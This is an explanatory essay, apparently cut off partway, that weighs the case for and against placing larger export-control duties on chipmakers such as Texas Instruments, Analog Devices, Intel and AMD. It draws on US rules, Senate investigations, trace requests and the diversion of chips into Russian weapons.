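# Should chipmakers bear larger duties to keep semiconductors from reaching sanctioned destinations?

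## How chips reach sanctioned buyers, and what the law already asks of their makers

Semiconductors, or chips, process signals and data in almost every electrical device, from household appliances to cruise missiles. Export controls are government rules on which goods may go abroad, to whom and for what use. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off most legal chip sales to Russia and Belarus. The main sanctioned destinations are Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. China is a restricted destination, where US rules bar only certain chips and certain buyers.

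American chips still reach Russia. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites Elina Ribakova of the Kyiv School of Economics, who told senators that a Ukrainian government agency had documented 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 2,007 of them (72 percent) of US origin. In an earlier count of 450 foreign components by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defense think tank, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices were the top two American makers. Neither company may sell to the Russian military. The parts arrive by diversion, the delivery of a lawfully sold chip to a barred buyer, country or use.

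People disagree about who should keep chips from reaching sanctioned buyers, and most sharply about whether makers such as Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Intel, AMD and Nvidia should have to know who their customers sell to and track where shipments go. The answer depends a good deal on what each party along the route can see, and on what US law already requires.

### The route of one analog chip

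This example traces how an amplifier, a chip that strengthens weak electrical signals, can reach a sanctioned buyer. An amplifier is an analog chip, which handles continuous signals such as sound, voltage or radio waves. It is cheap, long-lived and useful in thousands of products. The route below is a composite of what investigators and company audits have described.

The amplifier leaves the factory marked with its maker's name, a model number and usually other markings. The maker can use these to look up its own records, so it has good knowledge of the first sale. When AMD answered investigators' requests in 2024, it gave the manufacture date and, where it had them, the shipping date, the distributor and the intended end user.

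That first sale is often to an authorized distributor, a reseller under contract to the maker. The contract can give the maker some control. Texas Instruments' agreements, for example, include export-control terms and a right to audit. But the distributor invoices the next customer and holds whatever that customer said about itself. The maker learns of this sale through point-of-sale data, the distributor's report of which customer bought which part. Analog Devices has a team that searches these reports, along with inventory and order backlogs, for signs of trouble. Some customers buy directly from the maker. The Senate subcommittee's staff found that a buyer on Texas Instruments' website did not have to name an end user and only ticked a box to confirm that neither the buyer nor the use was military.

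Next comes an independent broker, who buys from the distributor, or from a manufacturer with surplus stock, and sells to whoever will pay. This resale of genuine chips outside the maker's authorized channels is called the grey market. The broker has no contract with the maker and does not have to report to it, and the maker's records normally stop at this point. The four companies that the subcommittee examined told it that direct customers were not the main source of diversion, so the staff concluded that the diversion must occur among those customers' own customers. Analog Devices' internal review identified brokers, open-market resale and third-party websites as significant risks, and the company stopped selling through them.

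The broker sells to a trading company in a transit country, a third country through which goods go on to a sanctioned or restricted destination. Investigators have named Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan, Armenia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, among others, though they attribute the vast majority of the flow to companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. The trading company holds the purchase order and the shipping papers. Its onward shipment to Russia may also appear in trade data, which commercial vendors collect and sell, so the last leg can be easier for an outsider to see than the middle. But it is hard to use that data to connect a trader's shipment to one carton that left an American warehouse a year before, because the broker's papers lie in between.

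The buyer in Russia may be an ordinary electronics wholesaler. Compel JSC, one of the country's leading distributors, imported large volumes of Western chips through Germany and Hong Kong after the invasion, according to a Royal United Services Institute investigation that the Senate subcommittee's staff summarized for a February 2024 hearing. The wholesaler then passes the amplifier on to a weapons plant.

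If the weapon comes down in Ukraine, investigators work backwards from its components. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that documents weapons where soldiers recover them, photographs the components and sends the maker a trace request asking who bought the part. A full reply leads to the distributor, and the investigators must then trace the part through the distributor's customer, the broker and the trader in turn. No one in the chain has the full record. The maker has a record of the first sale, customs data shows some of the final shipments, and the broker, who has the least reason to cooperate, has the records that connect them.

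### What the export rules cover

The American rules for goods with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything physically in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content (generally 25 percent of value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries), and certain foreign goods made with US technology. The rules therefore still apply to an American-made amplifier after it is resold. A foreign trading company that ships it to Russia is reexporting it under the EAR and needs a license, just as the maker would.

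Whether a sale subject to the EAR needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive goods by technical characteristics. Everything else under the EAR is classed as EAR99, which usually needs no license unless the buyer, use or destination is off limits. Many ordinary chips are EAR99 or sit in the most lightly controlled entries on the list.

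The rules for Russia are much tighter. The Department of Commerce's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), the first rule after the invasion, imposed new license requirements for goods on the Commerce Control List. The current text, eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, requires a license for every item on that list. BIS has since extended the requirement to unlisted chips by using six-digit customs classification codes. BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 746* names items, some of them EAR99, that need a license for Russia, Belarus or Iran. ArentFox Schiff's *What You Need to Know about the New Russia/Belarus Sanctions, Export Controls* lists processors, controllers, memories, amplifiers and other integrated circuits among them. BIS reviews license applications under a policy of denial but considers some case by case, such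 as those for flight safety, humanitarian needs and the local subsidiaries of American and allied companies.

Selling the amplifier to the distributor, the broker and the Turkish or Hong Kong trading company commonly requires no license. Only the last shipment is plainly illegal, and a foreign company makes it, far from any American inspector.

BIS tries to block sales earlier in the supply chain with the Entity List, which names parties to whom exports need a license. Listing a trader can cut off its access even to EAR99 goods. *BIS Adds 49 to Entity List for Sending Microelectronics to Russia* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) reported that BIS listed 49 companies in October 2023 for illegally shipping US-origin integrated circuits to Russia. BIS required a license to send them anything subject to the EAR and set a policy of denial for license applications. By August 2024, it had added more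 than 1,000 entities from over 35 countries in response to the war.

The list restricts companies by name, so a trader can set up a new company that isn't on it. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which would apply the same restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). For now, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is legally a separate buyer. Even if reinstated, the rule would depend on ownership, not control (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*), so a trading company owned by an associate of the listed firm could stay outside it.

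Law firms' accounts conflict on whether one part of the suspended rule, a warning sign BIS added called Red Flag 29, still applies. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), it would require an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of its customer, but not how much, to find out or apply for a license. Crowell & Moring advises that this duty still applies, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* describes BIS as staying all the rule's amendments. The extension also covers Part 732 of the EAR, which contains the red flags, so the duty is probably suspended too.

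### Chips made outside the United States

Many American-branded chips are made in other countries. A foreign direct product rule brings such goods under the EAR when they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or when they are made in a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Because nearly every chip factory relies on American tools, this covers nearly every chip. BIS used such a rule in 2020 against one company, the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) described the later version aimed at Russia as the Huawei rule "on steroids", since it covers an entire economy and many more products.

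Two such rules apply to Russia. The broader one covers foreign-made goods on the Commerce Control List, or in certain customs-code lists, when there is "knowledge" that they are going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, or into certain goods produced there. The other applies to Russian and Belarusian military end users, and the firms that procure for them, whose Entity List entries BIS has marked with footnote 3. Foreign-made chips for those buyers need a license whatever the destination, even if the chips are on no list, and BIS denies every application.

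Allied countries that have committed to substantially similar controls apply their own laws to shipments from their territory, and the two direct product rules generally do not apply to those shipments. So when a European distributor sells a foreign-made amplifier, European authorities may well be the first responsible for enforcement.

### The goods Russia seeks most

Customs codes are also the basis of the Common High Priority List, which BIS drew up with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) contains 50 six-digit codes, in four tiers, for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons programs. Tier 1 has four codes, which cover processors and controllers, memories, amplifiers and all other integrated circuits. BIS put these chips in the top tier because precision-guided weapons depend on them, Russia does not make them and few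 companies do. Tier 2 adds five codes for other electronics, including radio equipment and capacitors, that Russia may be able to make in part but prefers to buy abroad. The lower tiers include transistors, antennas, ball bearings, optical sights and machine tools.

The list is a warning to exporters, and the license requirements are elsewhere in the EAR. Sellers can use it to see which products call for extra care, and it gives analysts a common set of codes to look for in trade data. But the codes are broad. One covers every amplifier, whether for a hearing aid or a missile, and BIS notes that products under the top nine codes have extensive commercial uses.

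### When a company is liable

BIS can impose a civil penalty on a company that exports without a required license, even if the company acted in good faith. Under the Affiliates Rule, for example, lack of knowledge is not a complete defense, though it may reduce the penalty, according to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026). Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025) explains that the rules also cover indirect exports. A chipmaker that ships to Istanbul goods already ordered for Moscow can therefore be liable whether or not it knew. But if a chip goes into a distributor's stock and reaches Russia two or three sales later, the illegal shipment is ordinarily the trader's, and it is harder to hold the chipmaker liable without fault.

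The other way is to act with knowledge, and this is the one that can apply to a maker. The EAR forbid a company to sell or ship an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Under their definition, which BIS (2024) repeats in its guidance to industry, knowledge of a circumstance includes certainty and near-certainty, but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Regulators may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts it knew or its willful avoidance of facts.

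Suppose a distributor's report shows that a trading company registered in Kazakhstan a month after the invasion has begun ordering amplifiers by the tens of thousands. A maker that reads the report and keeps supplying the distributor for that customer risks a charge of conscious disregard, and one that tells the distributor to stop sending names, so as not to see them, risks a charge of willful avoidance. The law is less clear about a maker that never asked for the names. Ordinary carelessness does not obviously fit either description, although the definition of knowledge also includes "reason to know". The majority staff of the Senate subcommittee took a broad view, writing that companies which keep supplying distributors that have inadequate controls "may be in violation of law". Much of the dispute about new duties concerns makers that never asked.

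For foreign-made chips, what the seller knew can also determine whether the EAR cover the sale, because the broader Russia rule applies only where there is knowledge of the destination.

This wording has been in the EAR since 1996, and the text in force in August 2026 keeps the same test. A similar standard has applied since 1988 under the main US law against bribing foreign officials, where companies face liability for payments through agents. But the government has changed how it uses the test. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a July 2025 settlement with a seller of chip-design software over exports to China was based on "high probability" and not just on actual knowledge. That case concerned the company's own exports, so it is only a partial guide to how BIS would treat a maker several sales away from the violation.

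### Letters, guidance and company discretion

BIS can also provide this knowledge directly, through its public lists and private notices to companies and universities. Its 2024 guidance explains the consequences of each.

| Notice | What BIS communicates | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Supplier list" letter | Names of foreign parties, on no public list, that have supplied destinations or users of concern; the recipient may never have dealt with them | Check any transaction with them for red flags, and resolve those before shipping |
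| Project Guardian request | A particular party or product inquiry to watch for | Refuse or suspend the order and call the local BIS enforcement office |
| "Red flag" letter | An existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item | Resolve the warning before filling another order, or decline the sale or apply for a license |
| "Is informed" letter | A license requirement for specified items, parties or activities | Obtain the license; shipping without it is a violation like any other |

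A red flag is a warning sign that the seller is expected to resolve before shipping. The seller must look for positive evidence that the customer is no longer diverting goods, and should record what it learned and why it went ahead. If a company ships anyway after BIS has raised the flag by letter or Project Guardian request, that counts as an aggravating factor in any later penalty. A company that cooperates with a Project Guardian request earns credit, even in an unrelated case.

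These notices have grown in scale with the war. In March 2024 BIS began sending chip companies and others a "supplier list" drawn from commercially available data. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) reported that the list had 700 foreign suppliers. That July BIS urged anyone dealing in high-priority goods to check their customers against the Trade Integrity Project, a free British online database of companies that have shipped such goods to Russia.

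Most of what BIS has told companies about running their compliance programs is advice. The prohibitions and "is informed" letters are binding, but each company decides how to avoid breaking them. BIS publishes a manual on the elements of an effective program, which recommends a full audit every year, and it will review a company's program free of charge on request. For the nine highest-priority codes it has gone further and issued a sample certification for customers to complete, also as a best practice, which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted* describes as a way of gathering information before a sale. As of 2024, BIS did not prescribe what a program must contain. A maker of analog chips had no general duty to collect point-of-sale data or audit its distributors, and it could choose whether to answer trace requests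 from private groups such as Conflict Armament Research.

The Affiliates Rule, introduced since then, would in practice require companies to research who owns their customers, but it remains suspended. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened licensing and diligence requirements for semiconductor exporters, after allegations that a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia had diverted chips to China. The new requirements focus on AI accelerators, the costly processors that train and run AI models, and on the data centers that house them.

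Advocates of larger duties on chipmakers argue that the makers have the contracts, data and money to police their distribution chains, but too little reason to do so when the choice is left to them. Opponents answer that a maker can't track a cheap chip after a sale or two, so heavier duties would burden lawful customers while determined smugglers found another broker. Others would put the main duty on governments, distributors, online marketplaces and banks, which they consider better placed to detect or stop sales to barred buyers.

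## The case for putting larger duties on chipmakers

The fullest statement of this case comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired in 2024. Several others argue along similar lines. They include the KSE Institute, which is the analytical center of the Kyiv School of Economics, and Conflict Armament Research, along with Schneier on Security's *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, a 2025 essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier. They differ on remedies, but their reasoning comes to much the same argument:

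1. Russia's weapons depend on Western chips, mostly American ones, that Russia can't readily replace.
2. The makers of those chips have the sales records, the money and the contractual power over distributors to look for diversion.
3. Governments can't examine the trade on their own, because it consists of too many small transactions.
4. The makers should therefore do more of the checking, and since they have not done enough by choice, the law should require it.

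Most of the dispute is over the last step, which depends on whether the companies failed to do things they could have done. The Senate staff tried to find out whether they did.

### Why the chips matter

A Ukrainian count found that 72 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons were American. Elina Ribakova gave the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations a wider breakdown, in which 95 percent of the foreign parts came from countries that had joined the export controls and only 4 percent from China. She took this as evidence that the controls still give the allies leverage, since Russia would have switched suppliers if it could.

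At the subcommittee's September 2024 hearing, Blumenthal said that the four companies it examined had made more than 40 percent of nearly 2,500 components that Ukrainians had recovered. Naval Technology (2024) reported his breakdown as about 16 percent for Analog Devices, 15 percent for Texas Instruments and 5 percent each for AMD and Intel, figures he called rough.

These counts show which brands are inside the weapons, but not when the parts were sold or who diverted them. Company representatives testified at the hearing that the chips in Russian weapons tend to be many years old, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Calls for Chipmakers to Boost Export Compliance, Scrutinize Distributors*. If so, new duties would come too late for much of the supply.

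But some of the parts are recent. Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research told senators in February 2024 that his organization had found components made after the 2022 controls took effect, according to TechTarget's *U.S. tech used in Russian weapons despite export controls*. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Presidential commissioner*, Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions policy, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, described a drone that Ukrainian forces shot down in August 2026 with 96 foreign components, seven of them made in 2026 and three in 2025. An Iskander missile recovered that July had 147, at least 21 of them from 2025. Vlasiuk also described a circuit board with a Texas Instruments processor marked 1986 and AMD chips from 1996.

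The companies are right about older parts, since no duty imposed now can affect a chip sold in the 1990s. But the advocates have a point about newer parts, such as a chip made in 2026 that reached a weapon only months after leaving its factory. The first sale of that chip should still be easy to find in the maker's records.

Vlasiuk also offers the best recent evidence that Russia struggles to do without American parts. He says that Russia replaced the Texas Instruments processors in its Kinzhal missiles with its own microcircuits, but that a missile shot down in May 2026 had American processors again. He concludes that the Russian versions failed. His dates vary, though. In September he dated the attempted replacement to 2023, while Interfax-Ukraine's *Власюк* has him dating a similar attempt to 2025. Russia may also have returned to American chips because they had become easier to get,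 rather than because its own had failed. Either way, it did so while the controls were in force.

### Records, contracts and the volume of trade

Ribakova argues that control of the supply chain has to begin with the maker's first sale to a distributor, because goods become steadily harder to follow once an intermediary has them. Opponents cite the same difficulty as a reason not to give makers larger duties. Ribakova argues that it makes the maker's early knowledge valuable, because the maker has a record of the sale and, unlike a broker further along the chain, can be made to answer questions in an American court.

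Conflict Armament Research has shown how such records can be used to trace chips. Spleeters (2024), in *Testimony before the United States Senate*, concedes that makers have little visibility beyond "one or two layers of distribution" but rejects the idea that this makes chips untraceable. His investigators had taken apart more than 220 Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapon systems in Ukraine and documented more than 10,000 semiconductors. They sent over 1,000 trace requests to industry and received a little over 350 replies. By comparing the replies, they could find customers that several makers had in common and check whether those customers were still buying through third countries. They identified more than 200 unsanctioned companies of interest, half of them outside Russia.

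A maker working alone could not have produced that list, because it sees only its own sales. The method also works better as more makers reply, and about two-thirds of the requests had gone unanswered at the time. This is a good argument for requiring makers to answer trace requests, which would only involve searching records they already have. The list is confidential, though, and a "company of interest" is a lead for investigators rather than a proven smuggler.

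Spleeters' testimony also qualifies the claim that makers have the records. He said that missing sales records had made tracing harder, that confidentiality clauses sometimes kept companies from sharing what they had, and that tracing would improve greatly if makers required point-of-sale data from their distributors. So part of the information that would justify a duty on makers exists only if they insist on collecting it. They can, because they write the distribution contracts. An AMD audit official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that audits of distributors were "not difficult" and followed a script.

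Ribakova argues that governments can't do this work themselves because there are too many transactions. From January to October 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in more than 800,000 transactions, or about $11,000 each. An officer who spent an hour on each would need about 400 working years. Many of the goods also never pass through a country that enforces the controls, so there may be no customs officer who can stop them.

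The figure of 800,000 transactions counts imports into Russia, the last leg of the route, and includes bearings and radio parts as well as chips. A chipmaker doesn't see those transactions, but it could check a smaller set of sales much earlier in the chain, to its own customers and its distributors' customers. With so many transactions, inspection at the end of the route can't be enough on its own, but the figure doesn't measure how much a chipmaker would catch at the beginning.

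### What the Senate investigators found

Blumenthal's subcommittee opened its inquiry in September 2023. It chose Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Intel and AMD because their parts were repeatedly found in Russian weapons, and treated them as examples of the wider industry. It asked each company to explain its compliance procedures and how it handled reports of diverted parts, and to provide data on its exports to Russia and ten other countries from 2021 onward. Over the next year the staff read thousands of pages, received briefings from government officials and all the companies except Texas Instruments, and heard from outside investigators at a public hearing.

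The staff then compared each compliance program with BIS's guidance and with the recommendations of private groups. Nearly all of these guidelines are advisory, so most of the failures the staff found are departures from good practice rather than violations of the law. The findings come from the majority staff, who worked for the Democratic chairman. The staff examined no company whose chips seldom appear in Russian weapons, so they could not test whether companies with better programs have less diversion.

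The table summarizes what the staff found by September 2024.

| Company | Trace requests | Audits of its own export program | Audits of distributors' export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 since August 2022; no answers by July 18, 2024 | No full audit since the invasion; one narrower review | None since the invasion |
| Analog Devices | 20 since the invasion; no engagement by March 2024 | Reviewed part of the program each quarter, with no full yearly audit | Covered in distributor audits, but not at every distributor each year |
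| Intel | Answered 31, after 1 to 14 months | Described several reviews a year; staff could not tell whether any covered the export program | No routine audits; some commercial audits touched on the subject |
| AMD | Answered in 3 to 4 months | No routine audits | Covered in distributor audits, but not at every distributor each year |

The clearest findings concern trace requests. Texas Instruments received requests about parts from drones and cruise missiles but began substantive work on them only in February 2024, when the subcommittee announced a hearing with a witness from Conflict Armament Research. Intel replied, but more than two-thirds of its answers took six months or longer. When investigators asked which distributors had handled a part, Intel referred them to the list of all authorized distributors on its public website. The staff considered only AMD's replies useful. Because AMD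 also sells through distributors, this suggests that the other companies' delays had more to do with priorities than with technical obstacles.

To explain its silence, Analog Devices told the staff that it contacted Conflict Armament Research in July 2024, after learning that the group was a trusted partner of the US government, and asked it to resend its requests. A company may reasonably hesitate to give customer data to an unfamiliar private organization, but the group had been sending requests since the start of the war, and Analog Devices could have asked BIS about it much earlier.

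An audit can show whether employees follow a procedure, but it doesn't by itself keep a chip out of Russia. The staff's evidence that audits matter comes from the two companies that carried out special reviews after the invasion. Analog Devices' review led it to stop selling through brokers. Texas Instruments found three weaknesses that could have let its products reach parties on a sanctions list or on its own do-not-sell lists, and planned to fix them by the end of September 2023. Both found problems that a routine audit might have caught sooner. AMD, by contrast, said it had not audited its compliance department because it had not identified any specific issue, an odd reason given that audits are one way to identify issues.

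In July 2023 an informant emailed Texas Instruments about a customer of its largest distributor. The email named the product families involved and the companies they were meant for, and included photographs of boxes that the informant said were bound for Russia. Texas Instruments investigated and blocked the customer, as did the distributor. But Texas Instruments did not then audit the distributor to see how the customer had passed its checks, or whether others like it had.

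The staff concluded that the companies' efforts were "abjectly lacking". That goes further than the evidence on Intel, where much was unclear. The evidence better supports the staff's narrower claim that the companies tended to act after someone else raised the problem. For example, all four found risky customers in their distribution chains in early 2024, after BIS gave them customs data to check.

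### What the companies changed

These findings describe the companies in 2024, and some companies had begun to change before the staff published them. Analog Devices said that from its 2025 fiscal year it would audit the export controls of all its distributors annually and commission an independent assessment of its own program. AMD planned a special audit in 2024 of how its distributors assess end users and, days before the September hearing, committed to auditing its entire export program in 2025. Intel said it had new policies under review. Texas Instruments had begun searching its records for the outstanding trace requests, and said it now also screened customers against the Trade Integrity Project's data.

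Most of these were promises, and the subcommittee's follow-up report in December 2024 doesn't establish whether the companies kept them, because it assessed the four programs as of September 10. Blumenthal considered the promises a step in the right direction but too small. In his opening statement at the hearing, *The U.S. Companies' Technology Fueling the Russian War Machine* (Blumenthal, 2024), he called for quarterly audits and regular independent reviews.

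New allegations against Texas Instruments followed within three months. Bloomberg reported that the company had missed warning signs at three firms in its distribution chain, which had sharply increased their orders and gave Hong Kong addresses of a kind that front companies often use. Blumenthal (2024) asked the Commerce Department to investigate. Investors have also pressed the company, but a shareholder proposal for an independent report on its due diligence won only 19.17 percent of the vote, according to *Human Rights and Material Risks Related to the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment.

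Advocates can fairly point out that the companies made many of these changes under pressure. Texas Instruments took up its trace requests when a hearing was imminent, and Analog Devices and AMD made their commitments in the last week before another. A legal duty would keep the pressure on after the Senate inquiry ended. But the same record gives some support to the opposite view, since all four companies acted on BIS's requests without any new rule.

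### The comparison with banks

Nearly every advocate uses banks as the model. US law requires banks to check who their customers are, maintain a written compliance program that their board approves, and report suspicious activity. Regulators can fine them heavily if they don't. In 2013, two regulators each fined TD Bank $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious activity in time, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

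According to Ribakova, money launderers and chip smugglers both use companies with hidden owners, replace those companies often, and set them up in places with weak rules. Banks have built systems to detect such schemes, and she thinks chipmakers could learn from them. In June 2023, her institute published its first list of companies whose parts had reached Russia. She said several financial institutions then got in touch to ask what warning signs the researchers were using and how to get similar data, but no chipmaker did.

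That contrast is evidence about incentives, since banks have been penalized for ignoring such information and, until recently, chipmakers had not. Schneier on Security calls it rational for chip companies to put profit ahead of compliance under the present rules, and urges much larger penalties. But the essay's own example complicates its argument. It cites almost $2 billion in recent penalties against TD Bank for an ineffective anti-money-laundering program, but regulators had already fined the bank in 2013, so clear duties and a first fine had evidently not been enough.

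The comparison with banks is weaker on tracing. When a company in Dubai pays one in Hong Kong, both companies' banks record the payment. Each bank is usually under a legal duty to know its customer, and an investigator with the right powers can follow the payment from one bank's records to the other's. When a broker sells a reel of amplifiers to a trader, no regulated institution has to record where the chips went, and they may sit in a warehouse for years before the next sale. Banks have the most trouble with cash because it can also change hands without such a record. They do best when it enters an account, though Blumenthal told the hearing that financial enforcement can trace "even the most interchangeable goods, like cash".

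Ribakova acknowledges the gap in her own proposals. She told senators that serial numbers had been erased on parts found in Ukraine, and recommended mandatory tamperproof identifiers, with tracking systems that would begin with larger items and might eventually cover chips. Such a system would give chips the kind of ledger that banks already have. Until it exists, a duty to follow every amplifier to its final user would require chipmakers to work without the records banks rely on.

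A closer parallel is correspondent banking, in which one bank handles payments for another bank's customers. The first bank often can't check those customers itself, so it has to examine the other bank's controls and monitor the payments that come through. Similarly, a chipmaker can audit an authorized distributor's checks and study its point-of-sale data without interviewing every buyer. The comparison therefore supports duties that extend through the distributor to its customers, but gives much less support to duties covering the brokers and traders beyond them, with whom the chipmaker has no contract.

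### The duties advocates propose

In September 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' majority staff recommended that chipmakers:

- answer trace requests thoroughly and promptly;
- audit their whole export-control program every year, and particular processes more often, especially when problems arise or the rules change;
- learn more about controls along their distribution chains, including through yearly audits of every distributor;
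- routinely submit their export-control plans to BIS for review and comment.

The companies were free to ignore these recommendations. Three months later, in a December 2024 report, the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations urged BIS to specify what every chip company's compliance program must contain and to require regular outside reviews whose recommendations would be binding. BIS could either conduct the reviews itself each year or have companies hire independent reviewers and report the results. As a precedent for the second option, the staff cited the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, which requires businesses such as money transmitters to have their programs independently audited. The staff wanted the requirement to cover at least chipmakers and distributors.

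BIS officials agreed that they already had the authority to do this. They preferred voluntary cooperation because they thought it let them make specific requests of companies quickly and avoided writing one rule for businesses as different as a manufacturer and a distributor. The staff replied that some of the things BIS had to request were obvious steps that multibillion-dollar technology firms should have taken unprompted. The staff also found that BIS had worried that the subcommittee's records requests would make the companies less willing to cooperate. In the staff's view, a regulator that asks Congress to go easier on the companies it regulates depends on them too much.

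Basic duties need less flexibility than lists of names. A rule that a company must answer a trace request within, say, 60 days, or audit its distributors on a set schedule, would not need rewriting each time a new front company opened in Hong Kong. BIS is right that smugglers can change names faster than an agency can amend a regulation, but it could keep using letters and private requests for the names.

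Some other advocates would go further. Ribakova proposed regular mandatory inspections for all transactions involving controlled goods and end users in high-risk countries, where makers now investigate only when a warning sign appears. Schneier on Security called for audits of customers and "their customers' customers", and for a senior compliance officer on the top management team, like a bank's chief risk officer. Spleeters more modestly asked companies to collect point-of-sale data, keep better records and consider waiving confidentiality when investigators have evidence of diversion. His proposals, along with a duty to answer trace requests, fit the evidence best, because the information involved is close to makers' own sales. Inspecting every risky transaction would require much more of makers, and no one has yet shown how many additional diversions it would stop.

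Some Ukrainians have tried to establish a duty through the courts. Curriden (2026) reported in *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed* that five plaintiffs sued Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the Texas distributor Mouser Electronics over Russian strikes, including attacks on a children's hospital and a school dormitory. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew or should have known that their buyers were supplying Russia, and that American law routinely holds sellers responsible for foreseeable harm. The companies answer that export control is a federal matter, that Texas law doesn't make them liable for failing to prevent other people's crimes, and that the plaintiffs can't show which chips were in the weapons that injured them.

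A federal judge dismissed Ukrainian civilians' claims against semiconductor companies on July 1 but allowed the plaintiffs to plead them again (Brewer, 2026, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*). At a hearing on November 6, the judge seemed hesitant to accept that the companies had a duty to keep their components out of Russian missiles, and asked what duty exists under Texas law (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*). If the courts find no such duty, advocates will have to persuade Congress or BIS to create one.

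## The case against larger duties on chipmakers

Opponents of new duties argue that a chipmaker loses track of its products before smugglers get them, so heavier rules would mostly burden legitimate trade. Executives of Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Intel and AMD made this case under oath to Blumenthal's subcommittee on September 10, 2024. Blumenthal asked whether any of them denied that American chips were reaching Russia, and then whether any believed they were doing enough to stop it. Nobody said yes to either question, according to Rev's transcript, *Homeland Security Committee Hearing On US Tech and Russia* (2024). The executives did dispute how much more a manufacturer could do.

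### Too many chips, with too many uses

Shannon Thompson told senators on behalf of Texas Instruments that the industry ships more than a trillion chips a year (Thompson (2024), *Statement of Shannon Thompson*). Texas Instruments alone sold over 100 billion in 2021 and 2022. Intel's witness cited a similar industry count of 1.15 trillion for 2021 (Rittener (2024), *Written Testimony of Jeff Rittener*).

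Russia's weapons need only a tiny share of the world's chips. Its newer attack drones contain about 100 foreign parts each. Even if every part were a chip, 100,000 drones would use ten million, or one in every 100,000 chips the industry ships in a year. A smuggler can hide an order of that size among ordinary purchases, especially by splitting it among several makers.

But companies sell chips in orders to customers, and there are far fewer orders and customers than chips. Texas Instruments has a little over 100,000 customers and already screens every order automatically. Intel sells mostly to large manufacturers and has about 40 distributors. The work of checking customers and auditing distributors grows with the number of customers and distributors, not the number of chips. So volume better explains why checks miss small orders than why they would miss large ones. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin,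 the subcommittee's senior Republican, told the hearing that the diverted goods came to about 2 percent of Analog Devices' 2023 revenue, which he called "not insignificant, but not a massive amount". Diversion on that scale should leave some trace in sales records.

The companies also point out that an order of chips for a weapon can look like an order for a household product. Thompson gave the example of a transceiver, a chip that sends and receives signals. The same transceiver can be used in a heating and air-conditioning system or to carry signals between a cruise missile and its wings. A chip that manages the battery in an electric toothbrush can do the same job in a drone. For this reason, most of Texas Instruments' products are subject to the lowest level of export control and usually need no license.

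This objection is strong against any rule that relies on the type of chip but weaker against rules about buyers. An air-conditioner manufacturer has a factory, a sales history and a reason to want transceivers, while a front company usually lacks at least one of these. AMD's staff did not need to know what a prospective customer wanted chips for when they turned it away. Scurry (2024) told senators, in *Testimony of Tiffany Scurry*, that the customer was newly formed and had no web presence, which the staff recognized as a common pattern among suppliers of Western parts to Russia.

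Thompson raised the possibility that Russia strips chips from finished appliances, which no check on buyers could prevent. He quoted Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, who said she had heard of Russians taking chips from refrigerators, dishwashers and breast pumps. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), which draws on fieldwork by Conflict Armament Research, reports that the group has found no evidence directly supporting the story. Seven months before Thompson testified, Spleeters had told the same subcommittee that the story was false and that Russia buys its chips from distributors in third countries.

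### Old stock and the dates on recovered parts

Chips last for decades, and before February 2022 American rules let companies sell most of them to Russia without a license. Thompson argued that chips sold then may still be in Russia, and that hundreds of thousands of older chips, if not millions, probably sit unused in storerooms around the world. Her company studied a Ukrainian list of recovered parts and found some that it had begun selling as early as 1993, and many others that it had discontinued years before the invasion.

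The 1993 date is weaker evidence than it sounds because it is the year the product went on sale. A company may make a successful analog chip for 30 years, so a part introduced in 1993 could have been made last month. The discontinued parts are better evidence, since those chips must be old.

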